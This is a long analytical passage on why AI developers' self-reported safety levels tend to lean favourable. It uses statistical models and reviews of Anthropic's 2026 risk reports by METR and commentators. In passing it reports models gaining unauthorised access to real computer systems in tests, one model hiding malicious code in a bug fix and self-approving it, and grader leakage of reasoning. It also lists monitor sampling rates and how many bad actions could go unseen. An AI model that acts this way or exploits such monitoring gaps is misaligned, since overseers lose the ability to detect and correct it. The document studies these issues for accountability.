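A claim made without support is also an overclaim, even if it later proves true. Suppose a developer announces on Monday that its filter blocks 95 per cent of harmful requests, then tests the filter for the first time on Friday and finds that it blocks 96 per cent. The developer still overclaimed on Monday. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires a reasonable basis "at the time the claim is made". Later proof does not excuse a firm that had no such basis, although the FTC often sees little point in suing over a claim that proved true. The same rule seems right for safety levels, because customers rely on a claim as soon as it is made, and a developer that guesses will sometimes be wrong.

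Rounding is normally harmless, but it can hide a crossed threshold. For example, a policy might require extra safeguards if a model succeeds in more than 5 per cent of attempts at a dangerous task. The model succeeds in 27 of 500 attempts, or 5.4 per cent, and the developer reports "about 5 per cent, which does not exceed the threshold". Although the figure is rounded correctly, the conclusion is wrong because the developer rounded before comparing it with the threshold. Whether 500 attempts are enough to distinguish 5.4 per cent from 5 per cent is a separate statistical question.

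Overstating danger is overclaiming too. Testers could collect 200 prompts that got past a model's filter and report that the filter fails 100 per cent of the time on their test. As Bowman explains, anyone can build a test like this for any model that makes mistakes, so the score is almost no evidence of how often the model fails. Bowman's main concern is the related habit of understating what AI systems can do, sometimes in the hope of discouraging harmful uses. This can backfire, because a company that can see its system working has little reason to trust critics who said it didn't work, even when they later warn accurately about harm. Understating a model's abilities can also make it seem safer than it is.

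A developer that wants to be cautious can adopt a precautionary level and label it as one. It does not need to exaggerate the danger, even if that may seem safer than understating it.

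## Why developers that grade themselves tend to overclaim

A developer normally decides for itself how strongly to word its safety level. Even if it does so in good faith, there is a general argument for expecting the level to come out too favourable. The argument has four premises:

1. The developer gains from a favourable level.
2. The developer chooses the tests, the thresholds, the effort that goes into testing and the moment of publication.
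3. Readers cannot check the result.
4. Errors come to light late, or never.

If all four hold, self-reported levels will be too favourable on average, even when nobody lies. That tendency doesn't show whether any particular level is wrong.

### What the developer gains and controls

A strict level can slow a developer's work. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, it paused part of its work with the model, and a developer that pauses may lose ground to one that doesn't. An analyst told Axios in August that Anthropic would most likely be first to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work people can) if it carried on while its rivals slowed down. Anthropic also had to consider investors, because by October it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors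 Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

Developers also control much of the assessment. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between late April and early July 2026, rewording its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may well give such groups significant help, but that they do not meet the new threshold. thezvi finds substitution a reasonable scenario to focus on, but worries about looking only at that one. The new wording may be better, but a reader could fairly ask whether the models would have crossed the old threshold.

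This control extends to outside assessments. Developers usually share private information with assessors under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence when these assessments happen, what they cover and whether they are published.

Readers see only part of the evidence. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls against theft of its models and redacts the caveats on six of them without showing which six, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out. METR could freely publish its reviewers' main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to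 trust someone else's interpretation, which for most safety levels is the developer's.

Errors can also stay hidden for a long time. The setting that switched off Anthropic's weapons filters for its contractors also switched off the logging, so nobody could find the missing warnings without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic published its February risk report while this gap was open, and had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It eventually used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent. Staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that had not come from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, The Next Web reports, but Anthropic now thought it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

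In another failure, Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that the earliest incident dated from April 2026 and had gone undetected for roughly three months. The incidents came to light only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after that disclosure.

We know about these errors because Anthropic eventually looked for them and published what it found. There may be others that no one has looked for, and we can't tell how many.

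### The best of five tests

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of test can matter. Suppose a developer measures how well its safeguards hold up, on a scale where higher is safer and 70 is the pass mark. It could run the test in five ways, all acceptable to specialists, that differ in details such as the attack prompts they use or how they mark borderline answers. Each version gives the true score plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points.

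If the developer picks one version in advance, its reported score will be right on average. If it runs all five and reports the highest score, it will overstate the truth by about 1.16 standard deviations on average, or 5.8 points here. To get this figure, write φ for the bell curve and Φ(x) for the chance that a single error falls below x. The chance that all five fall below x is Φ(x)⁵, and the average of the largest error is

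∫ x · 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.16

The effect on passing is even larger. A system whose true score is exactly 70 passes any one version half the time, so it passes at least one of five with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. A system whose true score is 65, which should fail, passes any one version 16 per cent of the time but passes at least one of five 58 per cent of the time.

| Versions tried | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Chance of a pass at the threshold | Chance of a pass one standard deviation below it |
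|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 97% | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% | 82% |

Assuming independent errors tends to exaggerate the overstatement, because real versions of a test tend to share prompts, graders and mistakes. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement from picking the best of five falls to 0.82 standard deviations, but a system at the threshold still passes at least one version 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a single version. A flaw common to all five, such as too little elicitation, adds a further error that reporting their average would not remove.

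Staff could end up selecting results like this without meaning to. A team that gets a score of 66 might look for a bug in the test, find one because complicated tests usually contain a few, fix it and run the test again. If the score had been 74, the team would probably have moved on to other work. Every fix may be correct, and everyone may believe the final number. But if the repaired test gives a new, independent result, a team that reruns only its failures, once each, gives a system at the threshold a 75 per cent chance of passing.

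The calculation doesn't show that any developer does this, but outsiders have few ways to rule it out because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits in advance to particular capability tests.

### Silence and cheap talk

Readers who know this could adjust for it, for example by assuming the worst about anything a developer leaves out. Economists have studied when such adjustments work, using two standard models of how an informed party communicates with an uninformed one.

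In the first, anyone can verify a claim, so the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers then assume whatever a seller withholds is unfavourable, which pushes sellers to disclose.

Suppose five developers have models with verifiable safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If all of them stay silent, readers assume each model scores the average, 60, so the developers at 80 and 100 gain by publishing. Readers then assume the silent developers average 40, so the developer at 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer at 40 publishes. Only the developer at 20 is still silent, and readers can infer its score from that.

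The second model deals with claims that are free to make and that nobody can verify, which economists call cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the informed party will then reveal only a rough range containing the truth. The range can be narrower when the two sides want more similar things. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the parties can communicate everything if their interests are identical and nothing if their interests are directly opposed.

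A numerical version of their model shows why the bands are so rough. Suppose a model's true safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Readers want an accurate estimate, and the developer wants them to think the model is 10 points safer than it is. (For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the readers' estimate and the one they want.) Exact scores would be useless, since a developer at 50 would announce 60 if readers believed it. But two labels can work, one for models below 30 and one for those above. Readers estimate 15 when they see the lower label and 65 when they see the higher one, the middle of each band. A developer at exactly 30 would like readers to think 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no reason to prefer either label. Developers below 30 do best with the lower label, and those above 30 with the higher one. A third label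 would not work, because some developers would gain by misusing it. If the developer wanted to add 25 points or more, even two labels would fail.

In this model, readers know exactly how biased the developer is and discount its claims to match, so the bias leaves them with less detailed information but doesn't mislead them. An overclaim harms readers who take the label at face value or underestimate the bias, which probably includes people who see only "low risk" in a headline.

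AI safety levels are closer to cheap talk, because they depend on judgement and on material that outsiders never see. Only some of the evidence behind them is verifiable, such as how often a public chatbot refuses a list of requests. Omissions are also hard to interpret, because developers have respectable reasons for withholding information. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. It withheld some weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data. When a gap in a report might reflect a trade secret, a security precaution or an embarrassing result, readers can't assume the worst, and developers feel less pressure to disclose.

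The comparison isn't perfect, because overstating a safety level can harm the developer. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two models as the ends of a continuum. How far AI safety levels are from the cheap-talk end depends on how likely someone is to catch an overclaim and what happens to the developer if they do.

### Knowledge, reputation and liability

Defenders of self-assessment can point out that developers know their systems best, since they have the training records, the unreleased models and the staff who built them. An outsider may need weeks to learn what an employee already knows. The February report gives this argument some support. METR (2026) found Anthropic's published case for the "very low" automated-research rating too weak, but came to agree with the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, so the rating had apparently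 been right from the start.

But developers' knowledge is consistent with all four premises. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the informed party has complete information, and its interests still distort what it reports. Developers also have blind spots. Anthropic overlooked its contractor platforms, and when it published its August report it had not yet seen the transcripts of an important outside test of its own model. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to have them run many of the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them choose which results count.

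Reputation and liability are a more serious objection, because a company caught overstating its safety could lose customers and staff, and might lose a lawsuit. How much this deters overclaiming depends on the chance of getting caught. If the penalty is ten times the gain, a developer still gains on average by overclaiming when that chance is below 10 per cent. Developers can reduce that chance by keeping the evidence to themselves. The threat also does little to prevent unintended overclaiming, since the team that fixed its test after a score of 66 doesn't think it has anything to hide.

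Concern for its reputation can even discourage a developer from looking for problems. Anthropic searched for its filter failure, published the details and got headlines about bioweapons. A company that never searched would have avoided those headlines. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Some readers do reward candour, though. thezvi thought moderately better of Anthropic after the August report, having expected mistakes at least as bad and not expected the company to admit all of them.

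Developers are probably most candid about risks in documents that expose them to legal liability. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share offering that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. A company selling shares has good reason to disclose such risks, because investors may sue over any it omits. Anthropic also used a securities filing in November to announce that it had met its automated-research threshold, though fear of lawsuits may not be the reason.

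Developers sometimes give up money for safety, too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed commercially costly steps the company took within a year, including strict biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model and support for state regulation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that these steps were expensive but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced the company to take several of them. Costly actions are better evidence of a company's priorities than anything it writes about itself. These steps make it less likely that Anthropic would knowingly inflate a rating to protect sales, but they do not show that its staff check good results as hard as bad ones.

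### Anthropic's raised rating

The best evidence against the argument is that Anthropic gave itself a worse grade in August 2026. The rating had hardly changed until then. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 report used almost the same words. In April, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for" earlier models, and in August it called the risk low rather than very low.

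The change followed several incidents during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 30 July the company reported three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another from its own testing. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets, and Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to approve the fix.

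Anthropic could have defended a rating of "very low". It wrote that its own arguments "likely still support" that rating, and The Next Web reports that senior people in the company had argued for both ratings. If developers always picked the milder of two defensible ratings, Anthropic would have kept "very low". The episode therefore refutes the cynical version of the argument, that a developer's rating is only marketing.

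The new rating is weaker evidence against the claim that ratings lean favourable on average. A government institute had published part of the basis for it ten days before the report appeared. Unlike in most cases, readers could check, and "very low" would have been awkward to defend. We can't tell what Anthropic would have decided if the institute had not published. The new rating also seems to have done the company little harm, since it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios. In the same report, Anthropic applied the narrower threshold for novel weapons, so it was not uniformly harsh on itself.

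There is some direct evidence that the August report leaned in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review found the draft candid and largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had blacked out an especially informative incident in full. The review was written in 24 minutes and was hardly independent, but Anthropic called its criticisms fair, said that more time would have let it address some of them in more detail, and included the review in the published report. Nobody had to lie for that section to come out too reassuring, because Anthropic ran short of time and the wording it left in place happened to favour the company.

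### Do developers exaggerate danger?

Some critics think AI companies are biased in the opposite direction, and exaggerate danger because it makes their products sound powerful. The personal essay *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem* makes a moderate version of this case, without claiming that every warning is false. It argues that companies issue dramatic warnings while controlling the evidence, framing and timing, so the public cannot tell a real alarm from a strategic one and eventually stops listening.

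This objection challenges the premise that developers gain from a favourable level, and it has some force. A frightening announcement can put pressure on regulators and attract customers who want the most capable model. But the essay agrees with the rest of the argument, since it complains that the companies choose the evidence and nobody else can test it. If the critics are right, self-reported levels are still unreliable, but readers can no longer assume that they overstate safety.

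However, exaggerating a model's danger can also burden its developer. If OpenAI calls a model Critical, it has to tighten security and slow its work, which is a lot to accept for publicity. Vague warnings in interviews and essays carry no such obligations, so developers seem more likely to exaggerate there than when they assign a formal level.

A developer may also gain by overstating both how dangerous its model is and how well its safeguards work. Calling the model powerful enough to be dangerous suggests a good product, and calling the remaining risk low suggests a responsible company. The critics are mostly concerned with the first claim and the four premises apply to the second, so the critics and the premises could both be right about the same announcement. Readers then have reason to doubt both claims, and a single outside test of the model's abilities would settle only the first.

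## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety claims

Someone has to compare a particular rating with its evidence to find out whether it is too favourable, because general reasons to expect overclaiming aren't enough to show this. A few outside reviewers have made this comparison, mostly for Anthropic's ratings, and they have often agreed with a rating while rejecting the argument for it.

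Most outside criticism of AI developers' safety claims so far has been that the evidence for them is too weak. A conclusion can be unsupported and still be true. For example, a developer that calls its model low risk after one afternoon of testing hasn't supported that conclusion, but the model may well be low risk.

### Scores that rose on retesting

The 2025 post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined the documents in which developers present their tests for dangerous capabilities. Its main criticism was that companies concluded their models were not dangerous without explaining why, even though the models often appeared to do well on the tests. Readers could not tell what score would have led a company to conclude that its model was dangerous.

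The post also argued that companies were not drawing out their models' full abilities. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks for AI agents, it compared a score of 0.21 with a score of 0.51 in a retest. A score of 0 matches the code an agent starts with, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. On cybersecurity tests from Meta, retesting raised a score from 5 per cent to 100 per cent.

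Whether a retest overturns a safety claim depends on the score at which the model becomes dangerous. If that score is 0.8 on RE-Bench, results of 0.21 and 0.51 support the same conclusion, though 0.51 leaves a much smaller margin for error. A rise from 5 to 100 per cent would cross almost any threshold a developer might choose.

A critic who works only from published documents can show that a company's published argument is inadequate, but the company may have a stronger argument it hasn't published. METR could check for this when it reviewed Anthropic's reports because it also saw unpublished material.

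### The survey behind a "very low" rating

Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk from automated research "very low", on the grounds that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of even an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had saturated most of the relevant tests. METR obtained the survey questions and spent about seven weeks on its review.

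The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent, which is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

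The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" the stricter safety level, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered these minor problems. It was more worried that employees are poor judges of how AI affects their work, as it had found with software developers in its own controlled trials.

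Five of the 16 employees initially gave answers that implied higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with the others, so it could not correct errors in the other direction, such as an employee ticking "<50%" by mistake. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

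Anthropic then wrote that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, and the other 15 participants had given rather vague answers. METR proposed writing, more accurately, that one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up.

METR also thought the argument would have been too weak even with a perfect survey. A model that cannot fully replace researchers might still do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people decide only what to investigate. Progress could then speed up enormously without full automation. Anthropic also had not explained why automation would show up in AI research first, making it an early proxy for other dangerous fields. METR thought this claim was probably true but needed an argument.

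After all this, METR agreed with the rating. It had graded Anthropic's reasoning separately from the claims themselves:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's grade for the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
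| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR agreed with the rating largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic could not have had those months of experience when it published the rating. Anthropic sent METR some useful private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

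METR wrote a second version of its review to account for two corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would clarify that one participant had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the survey question. These corrections resolved one significant issue and one minor one. The objections to the survey and the argument remained because the corrections improved Anthropic's description of the evidence but added no new evidence.

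In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak.

By August, Anthropic had better evidence on automated research than a survey of 16 people. thezvi describes CoBench, a new test of whether models can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. Its best internal model, called Model 2, scored 62.8 per cent. The 85 per cent figure is a judgement, but the test at least gives outsiders a measurable gap to debate, which "<50%" did not.

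### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also had to say whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, since the company's research threshold depends on that. Anthropic plans to have four protections in place by the time its models reach the threshold, as thezvi recounts:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for problems
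- systematic assessments of how its models behave
- an internal team that finds more ways round its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do

thezvi thought in August that the company was not close to having all of them. If the pace had already doubled, these protections were late.

Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought readers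 would have learned more from a figure of about two than from a statement that it was below two.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than any realistic error in the estimate. If the error is normally distributed, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 46 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 42 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.15. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower these chances, perhaps to a third. But a one-in-three chance that the pace has already doubled is hard to reconcile with an unqualified "not yet".

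"Not yet" was therefore a stronger claim than Anthropic's own evidence supported, though it may have been true. Readers who knew that the company might already have passed the threshold would have had good reason to ask about the four protections.

METR concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These views are compatible because the threshold is only meant as an early warning. The danger that Anthropic considers most relevant is runaway progress, which it describes as an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. In the company's own example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain. If both figures measure the same thing, the number of normal years packed into one is

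log(10³) ÷ log(9) ≈ 3.1 at the low end, and log(10¹⁰) ÷ log(9) ≈ 10.5 at the high end.

A doubling packs in two, so a company could reach the threshold and still be well short of what it fears most.

Anthropic can reasonably defend its public wording, because its central estimate was below two. In the report, it also warned readers that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE notes, and mentioned signs of acceleration, according to Axios. Outsiders know about the private wording only because Anthropic showed it to METR. Still, readers learned only that the company had become less sure, not that it thought it might already have passed the threshold. Confidentiality could justify withholding the figures, but saying "we may already have doubled our pace" would have revealed very little to competitors.

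Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, later wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the post, which Brinsa quotes, he said AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", which is closer to the private report than to the public one.

### METR's own estimate of the acceleration

METR also made its own estimate. Most of the people who worked on the assessment thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace.

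The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis these scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

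The choice of models also affects the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic built Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.) Recent unreleased models make that reading less plausible. But Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make its later progress look faster.

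METR then had to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. By its subjective estimate, AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace went from 1 to 2, for example, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8.

Whether an overall pace of 2, with 1.8 from AI, crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on which of the company's two wordings applies. The threshold in its policy is doubled progress with automation as a plausible cause, which an overall pace of 2 would meet. In its August report, Anthropic summarised the threshold as a doubling "attributable to" automation. On a strict reading of that phrase, a pace of 1.8 from AI would fall short.

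Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure for their own productivity. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence, and that a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. METR had been just as wary of the February survey, in which staff impressions pointed towards low risk, so it seems to have discounted such evidence whether or not it was reassuring.

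METR wrote in its review that the July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger statement from Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who had read the assessment and Anthropic's policy. She wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. But METR was estimating the pace in October, when Anthropic had newer models than in July, so a doubling by October would not prove that the August report was wrong about July.

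On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in its securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on what its existing models had shown. The policy allows a forecast to count, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without conceding that it had been wrong in August. METR's work may have influenced the filing, but we can't tell from the stated grounds.

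The public heard "not yet" and then, less than three months later, "met". The change would have surprised readers of the private report much less.

### Checking the misalignment rating

METR had much less information when it reviewed Anthropic's rating for misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report and called their October review "relatively lightweight". They could examine whether the argument was coherent, but could not independently check the tests and logs behind it. Anthropic's comments led them to clarify some wording and improve their methodology, but not to change any of their conclusions.

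thezvi found a possible inconsistency in the public version. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, the kind that someone plants in a model, as "low". It also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" for the section as a whole. A total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that its "very low" covered only misalignment that arises by itself, since it had set the engineered kind aside. In that case the rating had a narrower scope than most readers would assume.

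Anthropic argues, in part, that its monitoring would probably have caught a seriously misaligned model. thezvi objects that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and that Anthropic noticed only when it later reviewed its records.

How much the monitoring can catch depends on how much it sees. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger lists the coverage for different kinds of internal traffic. One monitor checks 25 per cent of potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools, but only 0.2 per cent of most other traffic in which models use tools. If that monitor picks actions independently, the chance that it sees at least one of n bad actions is

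1 − (1 − sampling rate)ⁿ

A monitor that checks 25 per cent of traffic has a better than even chance of seeing at least one of three bad actions. At 0.2 per cent, it would take 347 bad actions to reach those odds. The monitor may also see a bad action and not recognise it. Another monitor covers some of the same traffic more fully, so the real odds are better in places, but a model working outside the common tools could do a lot before anyone looked.

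A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, since the company evidently understood its worst problems, but then had second thoughts. Anthropic also knew of simple ways to disable the monitoring and had not blocked all of them.

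### The filter failure that no reviewer found

The most serious error in the February report was its risk rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, which METR had not reviewed. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low but not negligible" without knowing that the filters on its contractor platforms were off. According to thezvi, Anthropic now rates the risk in February as "low".

This happened because the contractors' traffic carried a flag for internal use, which switched off the filters. The Next Web reports that the flag applied to roughly 50,000 people, whom only outside vendors had vetted.

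METR's February review covered automated research, not weapons. The rating that METR criticised as poorly supported appears to have been right, and Anthropic had to revise one that METR had not examined. Even if the review had covered weapons, METR would probably have missed the filter failure. A reviewer can find weak reasoning by reading a developer's argument and asking questions about it, but finding a fault that the developer's own staff don't know about would probably require access to the systems and some luck.

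One of Anthropic's two reasons for thinking that the gap did little harm is that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each, or about eight a day for eleven months. Most of this was presumably paid work on harmless topics, but the contractors had plenty of chances to hold long conversations. thezvi also doubts that long conversations are necessary, because someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

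Anthropic's better reason is that it searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. This is strong evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a single case. If the model used for the search had an 80 per cent chance of flagging each dangerous exchange, independently of the others, it would miss a lone exchange 20 per cent of the time, but the chance of missing all of ten would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

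In the same report, Anthropic disclosed another fault that it had thought was largely fixed. During training, the process that rewards a model for good answers sometimes also had access to the model's written reasoning. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, making it less useful for spotting misbehaviour. According to thezvi, the leak affected an estimated 5.1 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. Anthropic admitted that it had earlier believed almost all such leaks were gone, "only to discover additional sources".

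### Who gets caught

Nearly all of these cases involve Anthropic, but this does not show that Anthropic overclaims the most. It showed METR a private report with less certain conclusions than its public one, and it disclosed the filter failure itself. Reviewers would have found much less to criticise in a developer that had done neither.

Counting exposed overclaims can misleadingly make an open developer look worse than a secretive one. Suppose an open developer makes 100 claims that outsiders can check, and 10 are unsupported. A secretive developer makes only 10 checkable claims, and 4 are unsupported. Reviewers who catch everything will report 10 failures at the open developer and 4 at the secretive one, although the secretive developer overclaims four times as often. They will report no failures at a third developer that publishes nothing checkable.

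Our inferences about Anthropic are also limited, because reviewers saw only some sections of its reports and the company chose which failures to describe in public. Thezvi's favourable view of the August disclosures depends on those failures not being a small sample of many similar ones.

These cases show that a developer can overclaim even when it knows an outsider will read its evidence, and that an overclaim can be as small as one missing survey answer or the difference between "not yet" and "about two". They don't show how often any developer overclaims, and they provide almost no evidence about developers that no one has reviewed. The 2025 post on evaluation reports gives a somewhat fairer comparison because it used public documents from several companies, though its criticism was also limited to companies that had published something. To rank developers, reviewers would need similar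 access to each of them and would have to choose for themselves which claims to check, preferably at random.

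## How much evidence a stated level needs

A reviewer who calls a safety level unsupported needs some idea of how much evidence would support it. Statisticians can calculate this exactly for one simple kind of evidence, a series of tests without a failure. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries have done this for decades, partly to find out which claims they can't support.

### What a clean record shows

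Suppose testers send a chatbot 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. It may still fail sometimes. A chatbot that complies with one dangerous request in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of refusing all 300. The testers can rule out a failure rate as high as one in 20, because a chatbot that failed that often would almost certainly have complied with at least one of the requests.

To find the dividing line, let p be the chance that any one request causes a failure. If the requests are independent, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers conventionally rule out any p that would have given a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The dividing line is therefore where

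(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If the failure rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n trials without a failure give an upper bound on p of about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

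| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials for 50% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

The same failure-free record can support different claims, depending on the confidence attached to them. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, gives the example of a system that has worked correctly 4,602 times in a row. An assessor can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99 per cent confidence, below 1 in 2,000 with 90 per cent, or below about 1 in 6,700 with 50 per cent. All three claims are correct, but a developer that leaves out the confidence can publish whichever failure rate looks best. Littlewood shows why the confidence matters by asking whether anyone would want to fly in a plane if the regulator were 0.1 per cent confident that its software met the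 required standard.

One failure weakens the result considerably. If the chatbot fails once in 300 requests, the testers can only claim a failure rate below about 1.6 per cent. If they then fix the fault, they can't count the other 299 results towards the repaired version, since the repair may have introduced a new fault.

The same kind of calculation applies to the earlier example of a model that succeeded in 27 of 500 attempts at a dangerous task, when the threshold was 5 per cent. A model whose true rate was exactly 5 per cent would succeed at least 27 times in more than a third of such tests. The developer would need roughly 8,000 attempts to distinguish 5.4 per cent from 5 per cent with any confidence.

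### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

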